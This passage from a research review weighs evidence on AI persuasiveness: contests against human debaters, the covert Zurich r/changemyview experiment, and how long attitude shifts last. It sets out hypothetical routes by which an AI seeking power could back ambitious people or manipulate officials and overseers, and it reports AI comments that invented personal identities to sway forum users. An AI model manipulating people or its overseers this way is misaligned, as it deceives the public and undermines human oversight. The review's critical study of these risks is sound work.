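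AI's lead was twice as large over random laypeople (8.2 points) as over coached debaters (4.1 points). The reason for the difference is less clear. The tournament winners did 2.5 points better than random laypeople, but they were more talented, better paid and more practised, and the design cannot separate the effects of these factors. Pay alone seems to matter little, since the canvassers earned far more per hour than the debaters but were no more persuasive.

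AI was more persuasive than humans on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. It also led by 6.0 points when compared only with the 71% of human conversations in which the persuader reported relying mainly on stories, the other person's values or attentive listening instead of facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones.

Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with the various groups of humans. Some would have crossed the midpoint without any persuasion, but that should be about equally common whether they talked with an AI or a human, so the difference of 16.5 percentage points is more reliable than the 48%.

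An average could hide a few unusually persuasive individuals, so the researchers also estimated an effect for each of the 275 people who acted as persuaders in the first two studies. The best, a coached debater, reached 9.9 points, 4.0 below AI. The researchers adjusted each person's estimate towards the group average, which is sensible when the typical random layperson held only about eight conversations. Without that adjustment, three of 318 estimates (each coached debater has two) were nominally better than AI, fewer than the roughly 16 expected by chance alone.

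### Coaching the humans and slowing the AI

Playing against superhuman AI has helped people improve at board games. Hackenburg and colleagues tried something similar with 43 of the debaters, who came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see how much each of their earlier conversations had persuaded the other person. They could also look up, for any point in an old transcript, what the AI would have written in their place.

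The debaters partly learned to imitate the AI. Their messages grew by 19%, and they made 54% more factual claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the coaching may not have made them more persuasive. AI's lead shrank from 6.0 points before coaching to 4.1 after it, when each group of debaters is compared with the AI results from the same study. (The table shows a lead of 4.6 rather than 6.0 because it uses an AI average from all three attitude studies.) The debaters trained for only eight hours and might do better after a year of this practice, but nothing in the result suggests that the gap would close quickly.

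Elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write a typical reply of 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When researchers made the AI wait about as long as a debater and write about as much, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

Message for message, then, the AI argued no better than a well-prepared champion debater. The tie may even overstate the AI's skill, because the slowed AI exchanged 6.4 rounds of messages per conversation and the coached debaters only 4.7. The unrestricted AI's advantage was volume. It wrote roughly 1,900 words per conversation, compared with about 280 for a coached debater, estimated by multiplying average message length by average number of rounds.

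Some of that difference comes from the rules of the experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human conversations, and human persuaders could not type while they waited for a reply. They acknowledge that these rules may have slowed the humans. A canvasser on an ordinary messaging platform can paste a prepared paragraph. The experiment therefore measured AI's lead over people who had to compose everything live, which resembles a debate more than a text-message campaign.

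### Claims, true and false

The researchers think volume persuades people by raising claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues' Levers study had already found that conversations with more of these claims were more persuasive. In the contest with humans, the unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation and the slowed AI about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, differences in claim density accounted for 89% of the variation in average effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no significant difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans.

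Persuadees' ratings of their partners are consistent with this. Slowing the AI lowered its ratings for argument strength and for how much people felt they had learned by nearly 12 points each. Its ratings for enjoyment and for feeling understood fell by only six or seven points, and people found the slowed AI more human. Slowing the AI seems to have reduced the information it gave more than its warmth.

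Still, the evidence for claim density is weaker than the 89% figure makes it seem. That figure comes from fitting thirteen group averages, which is much easier than fitting thousands of individual reactions. The researchers also did not randomly assign the number of claims, and slowing the AI changed the length, speed and content of its messages at once.

The tie is also a little hard for the theory to explain. The coached debaters made 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies that they went from about three claims to between four and five. The slowed AI made more than twice as many but was no more persuasive. Either each claim is more persuasive when a human makes it, or something besides claims was helping the debaters.

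Liu and colleagues suggest instead that AI persuades by sounding certain. In their quiz, Claude used more words such as "completely" and "totally" than humans did, and this partly accounted for its lead. But DeepSeek used such words more often than Claude and was less persuasive. In the contest with experts, AI used fewer such words than the humans did and still won. Sounding certain may help in a quiz, where a person must pick one of two answers with little information, but it does not explain AI's lead in arguments about policy.

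False claims appear to be about as persuasive as true ones. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, both had about the same association with persuasion, and counting only the accurate claims predicted a persuader's effect less well than counting all of them. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. People also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

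Together with the Levers study, this suggests that false claims persuade no better than true ones, and hardly any worse, at least within one conversation. An honest persuader with plenty of true claims should do as well as a dishonest one.

Whether persuasion by volume counts as manipulation depends on why it works, which the data do not show. Each claim might add a little weight. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular reader. Or people might take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong, without judging the claims themselves. Volume bypasses the reader's judgement only in the last case. Researchers could test for this by padding a strong argument with weak or irrelevant claims and checking whether it became more persuasive.

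### Does beating experts make AI dangerous?

Many people quickly drew a conclusion about power from the result. Jack Clark, in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 462*, summarised it under the heading "if AI can out-persuade us, those who control AI can change society". The contest supports part of this claim, because anyone who would otherwise pay people to argue by text can now get more persuasive arguments from AI. Changing society takes more than that, and there are serious arguments on both sides about how much more.

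The argument for concern is that even a small lead can matter if the contests repeat. Suppose the results of each persuader's conversations have a standard deviation of 15 points. With an average lead of 4.6 points, a randomly chosen AI conversation would then beat a randomly chosen debater's about 59% of the time. But a side that wins 59% of independent contests will win the majority of 101 such contests about 97% of the time. Politics has many such contests, including local elections, committee votes, fundraising drives and arguments over who gets a job.

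An AI seeking power could also help hundreds of ambitious people at once, then concentrate on those who were getting ahead. One argument is that human dictators have taken over whole countries with only human powers of persuasion, so an AI that was slightly more persuasive could do the same by making more attempts and waiting for a crisis. It would not need to be hypnotic or irresistible. Dictators also needed luck, and most people with such ambitions fail, but backing many candidates would make the AI less dependent on any one person's luck.

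The small lead can only add up if people keep listening, and the quiz experiment gives some reason to doubt that they will. Claude's advantage over human persuaders was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about one point with each further question. Nearly all the decline came when it argued for wrong answers. Some quiz takers remained at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, and presumably realised that it was unreliable. After that, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. In the same situation, quiz takers followed human persuaders' advice almost as often as before.

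Answering ten questions in one sitting, with quick, checkable answers, differs greatly from politics, where a voter may never learn which claims were false. Claude was also still slightly ahead at the end, despite the decline. Even so, a persuader who must deceive the same people repeatedly seems less likely to succeed than one who meets each person once.

The calculation above also assumes that the other side has human debaters but no comparable AI. In the experiments, each participant heard either an AI or a human, and never heard an opposing advocate reply.

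The argument against concern is that beating the best human persuaders is a smaller achievement than it sounds, because even they move strangers very little. Elite debaters had years of experience, paid research and cash bonuses, yet the gap between them and random members of the public was only 3.6 points on a 100-point scale. Individuals within each group differed even less, with a typical standard deviation of about 0.7 points. Skill therefore makes much less difference in a conversation about policy than in chess, where a champion beats an amateur practically every time.

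That argument is right about humans but doesn't establish a limit for AI. The AI outperformed the debaters by more than the debaters outperformed random laypeople, so human performance is not the ceiling. A better reason to expect a limit is that the AI improved by making more claims. Going from about 12 claims to about 37 gained it 4.2 points. If each tripling adds about the same, the next four points would take more than 100 claims in a 14-minute conversation, which few people would read. This is a rough extrapolation, and a model might find better arguments instead of more of them, but adding claims alone seems unlikely to gain much more.

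It also matters which human skills the experiments tested. The blog post *levels of superpersuasion* ranks persuaders by level. Its ordinary human is about as persuasive as the best salesman at a local car dealership. The next level is the charismatic leader, who can get people to devote their lives to a cause they would not otherwise have chosen. The levels after that are, in order, a leader who does this to huge numbers of people with a message tailored to each, something like real hypnosis, and complete control of behaviour. The post says it would be surprising if anything beyond mass, tailored charisma were possible.

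Elite debaters who shift a stranger's opinion by eight points are much closer in persuasive ability to a car salesman than to a charismatic leader, so beating them does not show that an AI can do what such a leader does. Even great persuaders may owe much of their influence to circumstances. The post gives the example of Rasputin, whose hold over the Russian royal family depended on their belief that he could heal their son. Persuasion also often involves an exchange, and by default a chatbot has no money, job or social standing to offer. However, many people already rely on AI for advice, which could give it a different kind of influence that debating contests would not measure.

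For mass opinion, the low bar matters less, because campaigns already spend heavily on small effects. At the earlier rate of roughly 7 to 14 people changing sides for every 10-point shift, AI's 5.9-point lead over canvassers would mean about four to eight more people changing sides per 100 conversations. That would help a campaign if those people voted before the effect faded, and most of it had faded when the researchers checked five to ten months later. But cost could matter more than skill, because an AI that only matched random laypeople would still change more minds than a champion debater if it could hold a million conversations while the debater held 20.

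AI's average lead over human persuaders and the number of conversations tell us little about whether it could gain power by manipulating a few officials or overseers. That depends on whether one particular person will do something costly, and few of the humans tested were people who are good at bringing that about. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test politicians, negotiators or experienced salespeople, and they say such people might do better. Every persuader was also a stranger to the listener, so AI's lead may not hold against a friend, doctor or colleague whom the listener already trusts.

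Speech is another gap in the evidence. If AI's lead comes from its higher throughput, most of that lead should disappear in a phone call. The debaters typed at about 34 words a minute, but people comfortably talk at around 150, and an AI speaking aloud can't go much faster without becoming hard to follow. Faces and voices might help humans further, though earlier research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found that video was only slightly more persuasive than text and that attentive listening added nothing.

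The humans also worked alone. A team might close some of the gap if one person looked up facts while another wrote, as might a canvasser who could edit and paste text drafted by AI. A well-run campaign would probably have its canvassers use AI drafts, but no group in the contest did.

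## Judging the r/changemyview experiment

Writing speed matters less on an internet forum than it did in the contests with debaters, because a human persuader can spend an hour on a comment and paste in whatever helps. Forum readers are also unpaid. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team linked to the University of Zurich used the forum r/changemyview for the best-known test of AI persuasion outside paid studies. The team reported that AI-written comments changed people's views three to six times as often as human ones. It had told nobody on the forum about the test, and after an outcry it decided not to publish.

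### The forum and the delta

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. *Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016) describes the forum's rules. Posters must accept that they may be wrong, give their reasons in at least 500 characters, and reply to challengers promptly. When a comment changes a poster's view, the poster replies to it with a delta (the Greek letter Δ) and explains how and why their view changed. A program called DeltaBot confirms each delta and keeps a public ranking of the people who have earned the most.

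Few comments earn a delta. *The language of opinion change on social media* (2022) counted 38,165 deltas among 3.7 million comments on social and political posts, or about 1%. But many commenters try to persuade each poster, so posters change their views far more often. *On the Relation Between Opinion Change and Information Consumption on Reddit* (Petruzzellis, Monti and colleagues, 2022) collected about 40,000 posts from the forum's first seven years, and 47% of them led to a delta.

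A delta shows that a view changed but not by how much. *Change My View?* (2026) distinguishes full reversals from modifications of a view and from concessions that a comment made a good point, all of which can earn a delta. In the Zurich team's example of how the forum works, a poster argues that schools should pay teachers more if their subjects are in high demand, then gives a delta to someone who raised factors the poster had ignored. That sounds more like a concession than a reversal. The poster's view might have moved five points or fifty on a 100-point agreement scale.

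### What the team did

The researchers, who have stayed anonymous, described their method in an extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* Software first screened out new posts that required knowledge of anything after December 2023, when the oldest model's training data ended. This probably excluded many posts about the news. The software then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions, balancing the conditions by topic and reading difficulty.

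- **Generic:** the models saw only the post's title and text.
- **Personalised:** the models also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, as guessed by another model from the poster's last 100 posts and comments.
- **Community-aligned:** a version of GPT-4o wrote the replies after extra training on comments that had earned deltas before the experiment.

The first two conditions used a mix of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, all now far behind the best models. For each post, the AI drafted 16 replies. Another model compared them in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, and a semi-automated account posted the winner after a random delay of at least 10 minutes, typically about 15.

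The researchers say one of them reviewed every comment to keep out harmful or unethical content. But *do not worry about ethical implications*, Munger's critique of the experiment, quotes their advance plan, which allowed this review to happen "before or shortly after" a comment went up. Users could have read a comment before any researcher had approved it. Under the same plan, reviewers would delete any comment that revealed it was AI-written, so the review also helped keep the experiment secret.

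The researchers deceived the AI as well as the users. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduces the prompt for the model that guessed posters' traits. In it, the researchers falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent, so it need not worry about ethics or privacy. The experiment is a clear case of people using AI to manipulate others, not of an AI pursuing its own aims.

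### The results and the missing posts

| Condition | Comments earning a delta | 95% confidence interval | Percentile among all users | Percentile among experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18.0% | 13% to 25% | 99.4 | 98.2 |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% | 98.7 | 96.5 |
| Community-aligned | 9.0% | 5% to 14% | 88.9 | 75.4 |
| Human commenters | 2.7% | 2% to 3% | n/a | n/a |

The human baseline of 2.7% covers only direct replies to the original post. The forum's rules require these replies to challenge the poster. A reply counted as successful if it led to a delta anywhere in the discussion beneath it. The percentiles compare the AI with individual users who had written at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment. The "experts" among them had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year began.

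The random assignment makes comparisons between the three AI conditions more reliable than the comparison with humans. Knowing the poster's traits added 1.2 percentage points, well within what chance could produce, and survey experiments also found little benefit from personalisation. Imitating successful human comments seems to have made the AI less persuasive, although a gap that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time if the groups were equal in size. These community-aligned replies came from one model instead of a mix of three, which may explain part of the gap.

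Reports differ on how many comments the AI posted. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, a success rate of 7.7%. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026), which analysed the archive that moderators later released, gives 1,532 comments from 33 accounts. No published source explains the 251 missing comments. The most likely reason is that someone deleted them before the moderators made the archive, since the researchers planned to delete comments that failed review. The archive may also be missing one account, because the moderators had listed 34.

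The delta rates in the table come from a much smaller set of 478 posts. The researchers wrote their abstract while the experiment was still running, after commenting on 1,061 posts. They then dropped every post that had since disappeared from the forum.

Munger argues that excluding deleted posts could account for the whole effect. If a persuasive comment makes a post more likely to stay up, the excluded posts are mostly ones where persuasion failed. Such a link is plausible because moderators enforce the rule that posters must engage with challengers, and a poster who never replies never awards a delta.

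However, deletion seems to explain only part of the AI's lead. If the three groups were about equal in size, the 478 posts produced roughly 70 deltas. Even if none of the 583 deleted posts produced any, the AI's success rate across all 1,061 posts would be 6.6%, about two and a half times the human baseline. The 7.7% rate for all comments is close to this. It is therefore safer to say that the AI's success rate was two to three times the human baseline than three to six times.

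The percentile ranks are less robust. A 7.7% success rate would put the AI below the 89th percentile of all users and the 75th percentile of experts, the ranks that the community-aligned version reached with 9.0%. These lower ranks are only rough, because human rates might also fall if deleted posts were counted. They still undermine the abstract's boldest claim, that the personalised AI came close to "thresholds that experts associate with the emergence of existential AI risks", because that claim depends on ranking forum users by how often others gave them a delta.

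### What a delta is evidence of

The experiment's main strength is that its subjects were ordinary users arguing about opinions they had chosen to post. They were unpaid and did not know they were in a study, so they had no reason to please a researcher. Awarding a delta also takes some effort and requires publicly admitting that a stranger was right.

Awarding a delta also seems to predict what people do after the conversation ends. Petruzzellis and colleagues found that people who awarded one were more likely to change which political forums they wrote in over the following year. They were roughly 20% more likely to abandon r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump. This is only a correlation, and people who were already drifting away from a forum may also be more willing to award deltas.

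The experiment's first weakness is that everyone who posts on r/changemyview has asked to hear the other side and agreed to reply. They are also unusually engaged in politics. In the same data, they wrote about four times as many comments in political forums as people who posted on a general question-and-answer forum. A campaign or an AI seeking power would mostly have to reach people who had not asked for an argument. The one large test on such people, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026), found that eight weeks of covert persuasion by a chatbot had almost no effect.

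The experiment also lacked a control group of posts without any AI comment. Almost half of posters on the forum usually award a delta to someone, so some who gave one to the AI would probably have given one to a person even without the AI's comment. Without a control group, we can't tell how many posters changed their minds only because of the AI, and the figure could be anywhere from zero to 17 or 18 in every 100.

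Ordinary commenters are also a weak standard. Most write for fun, and some write one careless sentence, while each AI comment was chosen from 16 drafts and the median AI comment was 226 words long. Munger similarly argues that few people would take the time to write so much. The AI also usually replied early, which may have helped. Tan and colleagues found that in discussions with at least ten challengers, the first two were three times as likely to earn a delta as the tenth. The Zurich team says its results held after it accounted for response time, but the abstract gives no figures for this.

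The experiment would have had a better baseline if it had randomly assigned each post to either the AI or a skilled person paid to write one careful reply soon after the post appeared. The comparison with experts is a partial substitute, since those users had proved they could earn deltas. But they chose which posts to answer, and nothing required them to try hard each time.

Finally, the researchers did not ask the posters weeks later what they believed. Posters award a delta during or soon after an argument, so the experiment can't show whether any change of view lasted or affected what they did.

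### False identities and real arguments

Many of the AI comments claimed invented personal experiences. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes comments written as a male survivor of statutory rape, a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, and an employee of a domestic violence shelter. These are clear cases of manipulation, because readers would reasonably treat the invented experience as evidence. The researchers also deceived readers about every comment by hiding that an AI wrote it.

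Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to label the tactics in the 1,532 archived comments.

| Feature | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Disagreement or correction | 93.3% |
| Appeal to an outside source, such as a law or a study | 74.8% |
| Concession or partial agreement | 72.6% |
| Appeal to the writer's own experience | 64.7% |
| Reference to the other person's identity | 46.1% |
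| Claim to an identity, such as a profession or ethnicity | 42.9% |
| Claim to formal credentials | 3.9% |

They also looked for reasoning that relies on common mental shortcuts. They found that 43.8% of comments used a vivid case as evidence of how common something is, and 40.5% used something's resemblance to a stereotype or story as evidence of how likely it was. Unwarranted certainty appeared in 27.2% of comments, and dismissal of contrary evidence, which the researchers labeled confirmation bias, in 24.4%. No single type appeared in half of the comments, although the researchers wrote in the abstract that such cues appeared in "the large majority".

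These labels describe what the comments contained, not what persuaded anyone. Some also sound worse than they are. People post on the forum to invite disagreement, and citing a study is a fair way to argue if the study exists and supports the point, which the researchers did not check. Jaidka and Ahmed consider the AI's tactics distinctive because earlier research found that most human arguments on the forum made no appeal to authority, but that research covered other discussions. The labels for biased reasoning matched the judgments of two human reviewers about 95% of the time. That figure is probably a little high, because the researchers had used the same examples to refine the labelling instructions. They checked the labels for identity and authority less thoroughly.

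Measuring what the false identities contributed would require comparing the delta rates of comments with and without them. The researchers have not published that comparison, and the archive does not record which condition or model produced each comment. The Decoder suggests that the identities belonged to the personalised condition, but they must have been more widespread, because if each condition produced a third of the comments, the personalised one could account for at most 33 of the 43 percentage points.

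A rough calculation gives an upper limit on how much false identities contributed. Suppose comments that claimed no identity did no better than the human baseline of 2.7%. Comments that claimed one would then have had to earn deltas about 14% of the time to reach the overall rate of 7.7%, and about 30% of the time to reach the average of about 15% in the 478 surviving posts. A 30% rate is hard to believe, but 14% is plausible, so false identities could in principle explain the AI's entire lead.

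The AI's invented life stories probably don't fully explain its success, because AI has persuaded people in many experiments without them, and the human persuaders in the contest with AI did no better with stories and rapport than with facts. The most likely explanation is a mixture of long arguments posted quickly, selection from many drafts, and some help from invented experience. With a fourth condition that barred the AI from making personal claims, the researchers could have measured that help directly and deceived people less.

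### The dispute and what remains of the evidence

The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators filed a complaint with the university, asked it to block publication, and told users on 26 April. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, the university's ethics committee had by then investigated and formally warned the project's leader. It declined to block publication because it considered the risks minimal and the findings important.

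Two days after the moderators' announcement, Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and said the company was preparing formal legal demands. The university then told 404 Media that the researchers had decided on their own not to publish.

The university also distanced itself from the work, saying that the lead researcher left in September 2024 and began the experiment only afterwards, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. Before that, the ethics committee had reviewed the plan, called it "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. This advice was not binding, and the researchers broke the forum's ban on undisclosed AI comments. The committee has since said that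 it will review such studies more strictly and consult online communities first.

The researchers argued in their defense that the question mattered greatly to society and that telling users would have made the study impossible. The moderators replied that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum and had not experimented on anyone without their consent. That method is much less intrusive, but it can't show whether the original poster would have changed their mind. Even so, the researchers could have first asked the moderators, who say they gladly help researchers who do. The researchers later issued a full apology.

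Other researchers largely sided with the moderators. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias called the experiment unethical without qualification. The Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst told Horizons that research participants must know the risks, even low ones (*The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors*, 2025). No outcome of Reddit's legal demands seems to be public as of December 2026.

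The team found that no forum user ever voiced suspicion that the comments came from AI, but a covert campaign also has to get past the platform, and Reddit's systems did better than its users. Reddit said it had identified most of the accounts before the moderators' announcement, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* (Alpert and Adams, 2025) reports that Reddit removed 21 of the 34 accounts.

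The researchers decided not to publish because of how they had treated people. Nobody has shown that they invented or miscounted anything, so the withdrawal is no reason to think the results are false, but it does make them much harder to check. All that remains is a short abstract written before the experiment ended and an archive of comments that doesn't show which experimental condition each comment belonged to. The archive covers about 450 more discussions than the abstract, and the delta rates for those are unpublished. Nobody outside the team can test how much the deleted posts, the early replies or the false identities mattered, and no one could repeat the experiment in the same form without deceiving another community.

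The experiment therefore deserves less weight than the large survey experiments as evidence of how persuasive AI is, even though its setting was more realistic. It is good evidence that the models of 2024 could pass as people on a busy forum and earn deltas at least as often as a typical commenter, and probably two or three times as often. That makes covert AI commenting a credible tactic for the path through mass opinion, in places where people come to argue. The experiment offers almost no evidence about the other three paths, since the posters held no known office, took no risk and did nothing for the AI except award it a delta.

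## Checking whether changed attitudes last and survive opposition

A delta records a change of mind at the end of an argument, and most persuasion experiments also measure attitudes only at that point. The few research teams that contacted participants again found that most of the effect on political attitudes disappears within about a month, although a small part can last ten months. Opponents can reduce the effect much sooner, since a one-paragraph warning before a conversation roughly halves it and a thorough correction straight afterwards can reverse it.

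### What remains weeks or months later

Retention is the share of an immediate persuasive effect that is still measurable later. Most of the follow-ups in the table cover experiments described in earlier sections. The exception is a 2024 study in which Costello, Pennycook and Rand had GPT-4 argue with people about conspiracy theories they believed. The effect had not faded significantly after two months.

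| Study | Outcome | Delay | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, Levers study | Agreement with British policies | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| Lin and colleagues, American experiment | Preference for Harris or Trump | About 1 month | About a third |
| Conspiracy dialogues of 2024 | Belief in a conspiracy theory | 2 months | No significant fading |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, contest with experts: AI | Agreement with British policies | 5 to 10 months | 14% |
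| The same contest: human persuaders | Agreement with British policies | 5 to 10 months | 5%, not distinguishable from zero |
| The same contest: AI and canvassers | A new donation to charity | About 4.5 months | None detectable |

The longest follow-up took place in September 2026, when Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the people whom AI and human experts had tried to persuade. Among those who answered, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9). AI's lead was still detectable but had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5. People from the fundraising study received another £1 and could again give some of it to Save the Children. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on this second decision.

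AI retained at least as large a share of its persuasive effect as the humans did. The researchers had reason to expect AI's effect to fade faster, because long messages that arrive instantly leave less time to think of objections, and attitudes that people adopt without much thought tend not to last. But giving people many claims quickly doesn't seem to make the change in their attitudes unusually short-lived.

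The figure of a third for the American election comes from *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the experiment, and is less reliable than it looks. To estimate retention, Lin and colleagues mainly tested whether the people who had moved furthest by the end of the conversation were still furthest from their starting points a month later. That can be true even if the chatbot's effect has gone, because people's ratings vary a little each time, and a second rating helps to predict a third whether or not the conversation persuaded them. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) used the same method in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* and called the results only suggestive, because the method picks up lasting change from any cause.

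A direct comparison between the pro-Harris and pro-Trump groups put retention at 26%, but too few people took part to distinguish that from zero. The vote-choice results show how noisy the follow-up was. Right after the conversation, Harris's vote share was 3.1 points higher among people who had talked with the AI supporting her than among those who had talked with the AI supporting Trump, and a month later the gap was still 3.0 points. The corresponding gap in Trump's share fell from 2.2 points to zero. Chance is the most likely explanation, since it is hard to think of a reason why one effect would last almost completely and the other would disappear.

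Two small studies outside politics found no fading after two weeks. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a chatbot's effect on moral judgments was slightly larger at the follow-up, but the study had only about 50 participants. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), some of the 400 participants talked with an AI that encouraged them to reflect on the limits of their knowledge. At the follow-up, their gain in intellectual humility relative to a control group was 102% of its initial size, but the confidence interval allows for a loss of up to half. The AI in this study was also not arguing for a position.

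Changes in conspiracy beliefs may last longer than changes in political attitudes because people hear fewer opposing arguments afterwards. Someone who gives up a theory about the moon landing, for example, may not hear about it again for months. The evidence is mixed on whether the change spreads to beliefs about new events. Costello and colleagues had an AI argue against conspiracy theories about the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. Two months later, those participants had about half the odds of believing that the truth about a second attempt would stay hidden. The researchers repeated the study after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in 2025, with an analysis plan fixed in advance. About a month later, the conversation had made no detectable difference to beliefs about a mass shooting in Michigan, though general belief in conspiracies was 3.3 points lower.

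### A fast drop and a small remainder

No constant rate of loss fits both the one-month and the ten-month figures. If the effect shrank by 60% every month, a shift of 12.9 points would fall to 5.2 points after one month and 0.001 after ten, but Hackenburg and colleagues measured 1.9 points at ten months. A constant loss of about 17% a month would match that measurement, but it would leave 83% of the effect after the first month, about twice what the Levers study found.

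The figures fit better if most of the effect disappears quickly and a small part then fades slowly. To fall from 5.2 points to 1.9 over the remaining nine months, the effect would have to shrink by about 11% a month. The confidence interval around the 1.9 is consistent with monthly losses from about 5% to 25%.

This curve joins points from different studies, so it is only a rough guide. The one-month figure comes from nine-minute conversations with GPT-4o. The ten-month figure comes mostly from 14-minute conversations with newer models, on issues that debaters had picked as easy to argue. Neither study measured attitudes between the end of the conversation and its single follow-up, so they don't show how attitudes change in the first few days. A campaign would want to know this when deciding whether to contact voters the day before a vote or two weeks earlier.

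The average also doesn't show who stayed persuaded. A recruiter would much rather have one person in ten keep 19 points while the rest go back to their old views than have everyone keep about two, but either outcome could have produced this average.

Even the one-month loss would greatly increase the number of conversations a campaign needs. In the earlier example of a close race with 30 million voters, a campaign that won 2 votes per 100 conversations needed about 15 million conversations. If only a third of those votes lasted until polling day, it would need 45 million, more than one for every voter. At the higher rate seen among opponents in Canada and Poland, it would need about 9 million instead of 3 million, or one each with well over half of the rival's supporters.

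### People who do not come back

Participants who return for a follow-up may be the ones who enjoyed the conversation or took it most seriously. In the attitude studies of the contest with experts, 2,782 of the 4,055 participants, or about 69%, answered again. People who had talked with AI were as likely to return as those who had talked with humans. AI's lead over humans also remained when Hackenburg and colleagues gave more weight to returning participants who resembled the missing ones, and when they calculated how far selective return could have distorted the comparison.

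The remaining 1.9 points could still be too high. If the effect had vanished completely among the 31% who did not take part in the follow-up, the average for everyone would be about 1.3 points. The researchers also had more freedom in how to analyse the follow-up, because they had registered plans in advance only for the original experiments.

Other teams handled participants who dropped out differently. Lin and colleagues lost 16% of their participants. When they assumed that all of these people had returned to their starting views, the estimated retention fell from about a third to a quarter. In the Levers study, Hackenburg and colleagues compared the immediate and later effects only among people who answered both surveys. This makes the comparison fair for those people but doesn't show whether the effects lasted in the rest.

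### What repeated conversations might add

Someone who wants a lasting effect could repeat the conversations. Suppose a person talks with an AI once a month, each conversation adds 12.9 points, and 40% of the accumulated shift survives until the next one. The shift right after a conversation would climb towards 12.9 ÷ (1 − 0.4) = 21.5 points, and near that level it would fall to about 8.6 before each new conversation. But later conversations may add little new. If each one only restores the original shift, it would vary between 12.9 points right after a conversation and 5.2 just before the next, so a good part of the effect would still last.

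None of the follow-ups in the table tested either pattern. Participants in the contest with experts often had several conversations, but each one within a study covered a different issue, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave repeated persuasion to future work. Kalla's eight-week test of covert persuasion comes closer and found almost no effect. In the earlier quiz experiment, Claude's advantage over humans shrank with each question, mostly when it argued for wrong answers.

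*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), a four-week study of news judgments, found more mixed results. Talking with an AI improved people's accuracy every time, and the gain was 3.6 percentage points larger in the fourth week than at the start. Their accuracy without the AI fell over the same period. The AI's influence did not weaken with repetition, but people needed the AI each time to get the benefit. The AI in this study gave accurate help with news items, which is quite different from one-sided argument.

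Better data are becoming available, including *Talk2AI* (2026), a public dataset of more than 30,000 turns from repeated persuasive conversations, with measures of persuasion after each session. Isolating the effect of repetition would also require a comparison group that talked with the AI only once, and ideally a final survey months after the last session. Even such a study would not measure the effects of years of daily contact with one assistant.

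### Corrections and the other side's reply

After the experiments, participants went back to their friends, newspapers and opposing campaigns, so counter-arguments probably caused some of the fading. The follow-ups can't separate their effect from forgetting. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of counter-arguments in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI then argued for or against it.

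In the first two experiments, AI was on average no more persuasive when it argued against conspiracy theories than when it argued for them. A version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for a theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against one. The ordinary version raised belief by almost as much, 11.9 points. However, arguing against a theory was more likely to produce a large change. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points away from their theory, while only 7% moved that far towards it.

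Afterwards the researchers told the misled participants that the AI had deceived them, and a second AI conversation rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. With the ordinary GPT-4o, the correction lowered belief by 15.4 points, again to below the starting level.

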